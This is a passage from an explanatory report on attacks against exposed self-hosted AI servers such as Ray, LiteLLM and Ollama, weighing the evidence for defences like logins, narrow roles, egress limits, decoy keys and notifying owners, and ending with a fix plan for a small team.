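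Sysdig set up its decoys after each advisory, so they couldn't record anything in the first hours, and attackers may have reached real servers sooner than these times suggest. Zenity measured a longer delay for a LiteLLM flaw, CVE-2026-40217, which attackers tried to exploit within five days of its disclosure. Four cases are too few to establish a typical delay, and published cases may overrepresent fast attacks, because a company that sells attack-detection software has more reason to write about a flaw that attackers used overnight than about one they ignored.

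Even when the first attack comes quickly, there may be few attackers. Only one address exploited the Marimo flaw in those 12 hours. Its user read a file of planted Amazon keys and returned more than an hour later to read it again. Six addresses attacked the Langflow decoys in 48 hours. Four of them sent identical code within 35 minutes, and the other two sent stolen data to the same server, so there may have been only two operators.

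No demonstration code was public when any of these three attacks began, and Sysdig suspects that attackers used AI to turn the advisories into working attacks. That is plausible, but exploiting the Marimo flaw took little work, because the advisory named the unprotected address and an attacker only had to connect to it. Sysdig also concluded that a person, not an AI agent, explored the notebook afterwards.

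These delays are short compared with the time organisations take to install updates, which Sysdig puts at a median of about 20 days. The Marimo flaw didn't have a CVE number when the attack began, so CVE-based alerts would have missed it. Exploitation has also sped up outside AI. Sysdig cites the Zero Day Clock, which tracks exploitation across all kinds of software and found that the median time from disclosure to exploitation fell from 771 days in 2018 to hours in 2024.

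### What decoys miss

Decoys on the public internet mainly attract people searching for any open service. An intruder who enters an office network through an infected laptop may find an open notebook there without ever contacting a decoy. People who want a particular company's data will go to that company's systems, not to an anonymous server with no customers.

Simple decoys also record only the start of an attack. The RAGFlow intruders that Microsoft investigated first made the server contact a callback service, then ran their own code on the server several days later. A decoy like InferD would have recorded the first request but not contacted the callback service, so the intruders might not have returned. Even if a decoy had let them in, their hidden hook would have captured nothing, because a decoy has no customers to enter their keys.

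Skilled attackers may recognise a decoy and leave without revealing their methods. InferD could record stolen keys and long sessions by AI agents, but it recorded no use of its planted keys and no multi-step agent sessions. Hammouchi and Lenzini explain that they hadn't put the keys anywhere thieves would find them, and that the most capable visitors could have noticed that InferD didn't reason. They therefore treat the absence of such attacks as a limit of the deployment, not as evidence that such attackers are rare. HD Moore's experiment supports that caution, because thieves did obtain and try to use the fake secrets that his team sent through real AI services.

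## Which defences work, and how strong is the evidence?

Owners could have protected most of the open services described so far by simply taking them off the public internet or requiring a login. Researchers know less about how much any defence helps across thousands of operators, because they have seldom compared those who adopted it with those who didn't. One exception is telling owners about an error, which researchers have tested in a randomised trial. The evidence for the other defences comes from comparisons between products, individual intrusions, one experiment with decoy keys and expert advice.

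| Defence | Main cost | Evidence that it helps in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of services | Staff time and false alarms | Expert advice |
| Local-only listening, private networks | Colleagues need another way in | Clear mechanism, no clean before-and-after count |
| Login by default | Every program needs the credential | Comparisons between tools |
| Row-level rules, separate rights | New rules for each table or program | Clear mechanism, little measurement |
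| Narrow roles, short-lived secrets | Setup and renewal | Individual intrusions |
| Limits on outgoing traffic | Keeping a list of allowed addresses | Individual intrusions and expert advice |
| Spending caps | Legitimate work may stop | Arithmetic and expert advice |
| Alerts on unusual programs | False alarms | Individual intrusions |
| Decoy keys | Very little | One experiment |
| Telling owners | Finding the right address | A randomised trial |

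### Keeping outsiders away

An inventory records each service an organisation runs, who looks after it and whether outsiders can reach it. Cloud account records supply part of the list, and a scan of the organisation's own addresses can find services that nobody recorded. Wiz reports self-hosted AI software in 90% of cloud environments, so a company that thinks it has none should probably check. Saglam suggests also checking the files that specify which version of Ray a project uses, and the images used by automated build machines.

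Small organisations can get outside help. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit, scans the internet for known weaknesses and sends reports to anyone who can prove they own the addresses (Chen and van der Ham-de Vos, 2025, *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?*).

Automatic checks also produce false alarms. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of servers that connect models to tools through MCP, tested a pattern-matching scanner for command injection, a flaw that lets outsiders run commands. The scanner overstated the problem by a factor of six. At that rate, about five in six warnings would be false.

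When a program listens only locally, colleagues can still use it through an SSH tunnel, an encrypted connection that makes a remote program appear to run on their own computer. Ray has a command that sets one up for its dashboard.

A private network protects several machines at once, but Saglam warns that every host inside the boundary can effectively submit work to the Ray cluster. A company-wide network is therefore a weak boundary. Giving the cluster its own network takes more work, but it keeps an infected laptop in the sales department from reaching the job interface.

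These measures clearly work while they are in place, because outsiders can't use a program they can't contact. But nobody has good measurements of how often operators keep them in place.

### Logins and separate rights

Requiring a login keeps out strangers who can reach a service, but every legitimate program then needs the credential too. According to Ray's documentation for version 2.61, the machines in the cluster and every computer that submits work to it need the login token. The monitoring software that collects performance figures also needs the token, unless the operator exempts it. Operators who switch the login off have to do so everywhere, because a cluster without the login rejects programs that present a token.

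Automation removes much of this work. According to Anyscale, Ray's client programs attach the token automatically. On Kubernetes, a companion program called KubeRay can create a random token and supply it through an environment variable, according to Ray's setup guide. Ray's maintainers generally prefer to store the token in a file, because other code may be able to read the variable.

Giving each program its own account, with only the rights it needs, limits what someone can do with a valid login. The shop's chatbot needs to read the return policy, but only the program that loads documents needs to change it. Someone who steals the chatbot's login could then read the policy but not shorten the return period. Row-level rules set similar limits for individual records. Developers have to update the rights and the rules whenever they add a table or a program. As Moltbook's partial fix showed,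 they also have to test write access, not just read access.

*VectorSmuggle* (2026) points out that vector databases usually offer encryption, roles and access logs, but none of these examines the embeddings themselves. An insider with permission to add entries could therefore hide stolen data in the numbers that make up an embedding. The paper proposes software that flags unusual embeddings, along with digital signatures that reveal any later change, provided the intruder can't use the signing key.

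### What happened when makers changed a default

Several database makers have changed their default settings. Counting open services before and after each change is the obvious way to test its effect, but the available counts don't allow a clean comparison.

*SoK* (2016), a survey of insecure protocol designs, reports more than 40,000 unprotected MongoDB databases in February 2015. From version 3.6, released in 2017, all MongoDB installations accepted only local connections by default, but still did not require a login. *NoSQL security* (2022) later classed 83.3% of the MongoDB databases it examined as compromised and another 4.2% as exposing sensitive data. Those percentages could have come from a sample as small as 24 databases. They show that open databases were still often compromised, but not whether the new default had made open databases less common.

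Safer default settings seem at first to have failed for Redis. In 2016 its developers changed the default configuration to accept only local connections, and added a mode that refuses outside requests if nobody has set a password. *Revealing the Black Box of Device Search Engine* (2024) found that 59,725 of the 79,664 Redis hosts listed on Shodan, or 75%, still answered without a login.

But that percentage can't measure a local-only default, because the servers it protects disappear from the scan. Suppose outsiders can reach 1,000 servers, of which 750 are open, and a new default takes 90% of each kind off the internet:

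| | Servers found by the scan | Open servers | Share open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old default | 1,000 | 750 | 75% |
| New default | 100 | 75 | 75% |

The default has prevented 675 open servers, yet the share hasn't changed. A fair test requires the number of open servers and, ideally, the number of installations, since a tool may become more popular over the same years.

The evidence is even weaker for Elasticsearch and Jupyter. Elasticsearch's developers turned on login by default in 2022, and Jupyter's began requiring a token in 2016. The token may explain why Hou and colleagues got no files or sessions from exposed Jupyter servers, but they had no earlier sample for comparison.

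The best evidence for requiring a login by default is still a comparison of two tools. Exposed copies of Ollama are usually open to anyone, while exposed copies of Open WebUI rarely are. The tools may attract different people, though, so the default login may not explain the whole difference.

*Exposed by Design* (2026) found no login on 91.8% of the internet-facing MCP servers it tested. MCP's designers first expected each server to run on the same machine as the AI program, where the operating system keeps other users out. They specified network connections later, and the standard starter tool creates a network server without a login. *Same Name, Different Server* reports unauthenticated exposure of only 6.8%, probably because it covers MCP servers in general and not just those that researchers found online. Both papers attribute the missing logins to the defaults and recommend having logins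 on by default, but neither tested whether that would work.

Ray's change is too recent for scans to show its effect, and it doesn't protect clusters running older versions. Comparing exposed clusters on versions 2.58 and 2.61 would help show whether it works, although careful operators probably upgrade sooner, which could skew the comparison.

### Limiting how far an intruder gets

Narrow cloud roles remove routes between components, as the shop's map showed. They take time to set up because someone must work out which files and services each program uses. If a role leaves one out, the program stops working, so teams under pressure tend to grant too much access. In the Marimo intrusion, one unnecessary permission let the intruder use the notebook's cloud key to fetch the login for another machine.

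Short-lived secrets expire after minutes or hours, so programs have to keep fetching new ones. They should hurt the trade in stolen keys, since some thieves seem to hold keys for weeks before using them. They are less useful against someone who acts at once. The second Marimo intruder got from the notebook to the SSH gateway in eight seconds, long before almost any secret would expire.

Keeping secrets out of a program's environment makes them harder to steal, but a gateway that fetches a key from a secret store still has to hold it in memory while using it. Wiz saw attackers read LiteLLM's master key from the memory of the running program. A safer design gives the key to a separate program, called a credential proxy, that adds it to outgoing requests. *Caging the Agents* (2026) uses one for AI agents in healthcare, alongside stronger container isolation and limits on outgoing traffic. An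 intruder who controls the agent could still send requests through the proxy, but couldn't take the key and sell it. The proxy is also another program to maintain and another target for attackers.

Microsoft recommends blocking all outgoing traffic except to a list of necessary services. The LiteLLM intruders tried several ways of sending out stolen keys, and a strict list could have blocked them all. Microsoft also recommends filtering and logging DNS requests, which look up the addresses behind domain names, because intruders can hide data in the names they request.

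Such a list wouldn't have stopped the key-stealing program sent to the InferD decoys, because the program needed no outgoing connection. It might not have stopped the ShadowRay 2.0 intruders either, because they fetched instructions from GitLab and GitHub, which many engineering teams would have to allow. Operators also have to update the list when they add a model provider or download new software, and a missing entry can stop legitimate work.

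Spending caps limit the damage from stolen model access. Microsoft suggests giving each team its own virtual key with a cap instead of sharing a master key. A $50 cap would run out in about 19 seconds at the $9,300 an hour that the Polish taxi company reported, if the gateway enforced the cap immediately. It would also cut off a team having an unusually busy day. The cap applies only to requests that go through the gateway, so a thief who copies the provider's own key can bypass it. The operator therefore needs a second limit at the provider, if the provider offers one that stops requests rather than just sending a warning.

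Microsoft based its recommendations on three intrusions and didn't test how much each recommendation would reduce harm. In May 2025, US agencies including the NSA and CISA published *AI Data Security* with partners from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance recommends restricting access to data, encrypting it, recording where it came from and signing approved changes, but it doesn't include tests of how much each measure would reduce harm either. These measures are sensible and have long been used outside AI, but a small team can't tell from the guidance which to adopt first.

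### Noticing an intruder

Operators can set up an alert for when a gateway or model server starts a shell (a command line). This was the earliest useful sign in the LiteLLM intrusion. Wiz recommends such alerts because they can catch an intruder regardless of which flaw they used to get in.

The alert works less well for software such as Kestra and Ray, which routinely starts other programs, so the operator has to distinguish an intruder's commands from ordinary jobs. The alert can also miss code that runs inside the original program, as in the early stages of the RAGFlow intrusion. Microsoft's search rules look for combinations, such as a gateway that starts a shell, reads secrets and contacts an unfamiliar address. That should reduce false alarms, but Microsoft gives no measured false-alarm rate.

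Checking for a sudden rise in the bill is a cheaper way to detect misuse, but the warning comes late. It reveals large-scale use of a paid model, but not the copying of a database or the unauthorised use of someone's graphics card at home.

Decoy keys can reveal a theft that leaves no other trace. The operator stores an unused key with the real ones and gets an alert if anyone tries it. HD Moore's experiment, which exposed breaches at three AI providers, is unusually good evidence for this method. But the lack of an alert is weak evidence that nothing was stolen, because a thief may not find the decoy or try it.

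### Telling owners

Researchers who find an exposed service can warn its owner. Maass, Clement and Hollick (2021), in *Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day*, tested such warnings on 1,359 operators of German websites that were accidentally leaking information. They randomly assigned the operators to receive a letter, an email or nothing, then checked the sites for a month.

| Message | Operators | Fixed everything |
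|---|---|---|
| Letter | 500 | 59.0% |
| Email | 555 | 40.0% |
| None | 304 | 4.3% |

The study had an unnotified comparison group, so we can be fairly sure that the messages caused most of the repairs. Sending 500 letters cost about €400 and took about five hours, not counting the time spent finding addresses. Describing a possible attack made almost no difference in emails, and letters that described one had a success rate of 51.9%, against 64.3% for those that didn't. Maass and colleagues offer several explanations but can't confirm any.

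Getting operators to fix AI servers would probably be harder. Most of the German operators had only left a diagnostic page public, which they could fix by deleting a file. German law also requires websites to publish a postal address, whereas many AI services have no domain name. In most of the campaigns that Chen and van der Ham-de Vos reviewed, emails led to repairs in no more than about 30% of cases. The lowest rate, 2.25%, was for misconfigured servers behind internet-connected devices. These servers resemble AI servers more than public websites do. An early campaign reached 57%, but it concerned Heartbleed, a flaw that had been in the news for three weeks.

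Internet providers can reach customers whom researchers can't identify. In one campaign, a provider limited some customers' connections until they dealt with a warning, and 86.6% of them fixed the problem, compared with 75.1% of those who got only an email. The difference is a better guide to the effect of limiting connections than either rate alone, because some customers would have fixed the problem anyway. This approach might suit Ollama servers in people's homes, although a provider may not want to interrupt paying customers.

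National response teams can also pass warnings on. *Don't Get Hijacked* (2024) describes three campaigns about domain-name servers that accepted changes from strangers. One campaign contacted 168 national teams and let them compare their progress. By the end, 97.96% of the vulnerable domains were safe but only 53.59% of the vulnerable servers were, which suggests that a few large operators managed most of the domains. Hou and colleagues found a similar concentration among AI services, with thousands on just two addresses, so reaching one operator might close them all.

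Public warnings need no addresses, but there is little sign that they have reduced exposure. Cisco publicised 1,139 exposed Ollama servers in September 2025, and *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* reports that the same Shodan search found more than 25,000 in April 2026. The article says that Shodan had become better at recognising Ollama, but that this is unlikely to explain the whole increase. Better recognition probably explains most of it, because Censys had already counted 21,100 hosts around the time of Cisco's scan. On that basis, the real rise was nearer 20%. These counts can't show whether it would have been larger without the warnings.

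### Fixing a small team's system

Suppose a team of three runs Ollama, the vector database Qdrant and a LiteLLM gateway in containers on one rented machine. The team's chatbot runs on a second machine. Docker has opened the ports of all three programs to the internet. Ollama and Qdrant require no login. The gateway still has the master key from the beginner's guide, and the chatbot uses the same key.

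| Order | Fix | Error it removes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | List every container and try its port from a phone's mobile connection | Exposure nobody knew about |
| 2 | Put Ollama and Qdrant on a private container network with no public ports | Unnecessary exposure and, for outsiders, the missing logins |
| 3 | Let only the chatbot's machine and the team's private connection reach the gateway | Unnecessary exposure |
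| 4 | Rebuild the machine from clean, updated images and set a new master key | Default password, known flaws and anything an intruder left behind |
| 5 | Cancel and replace every provider key and password the old machine held | Secrets that outsiders may have copied |
| 6 | Give the chatbot a capped virtual key for the gateway and a read-only key for Qdrant | Permissions that are too wide |
| 7 | Limit outgoing traffic, add a shell alert and plant a decoy key | No direct error, but slower spread and earlier warning |

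Fixes 1 to 3 come first because they are quick and shut out strangers before the team has worked out what happened. Fix 5 has to follow fix 4 because a hidden program like the one in the RAGFlow intrusion could also copy any new provider keys the team entered on the old machine.

The team should also delete the Qdrant database and reload it from the original documents, since anyone could have changed the stored copies. If the originals were stored elsewhere, this is easier than checking thousands of passages.

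Fixes 1 to 5 deal with the team's most urgent problems and need no new product. Fix 7 takes the most upkeep, and a team with very little time could start with just the decoy key and a billing alert.

### What the fixes leave open

The gateway's new login could still fail. Outsiders used software flaws to bypass logins in both LiteLLM and Kestra, so the team also needs the firewall rule in fix 3. Wiz advises installing updates without waiting for a CVE number or the next maintenance day, because attackers study fixes as soon as the code is public. But a company that installs every release immediately may install a compromised one, as happened to LiteLLM users.

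Any of the three engineers could copy the master key, and if they share it, the team can't tell from the gateway's logs who used it. Individual accounts would make misuse easier to trace and let the team remove one person's access when they leave, but they wouldn't stop insiders from abusing the access their work requires.

The inventory covers only what the team knows to look for. An engineer might start a second copy of Ollama and Qdrant on a personal cloud account for a weekend demonstration, load the company's documents and forget to shut it down. The company's firewall rules wouldn't apply there, and a scan of its own addresses wouldn't find the server. The company might not learn of the server until an outsider found it and worked out whom to tell.
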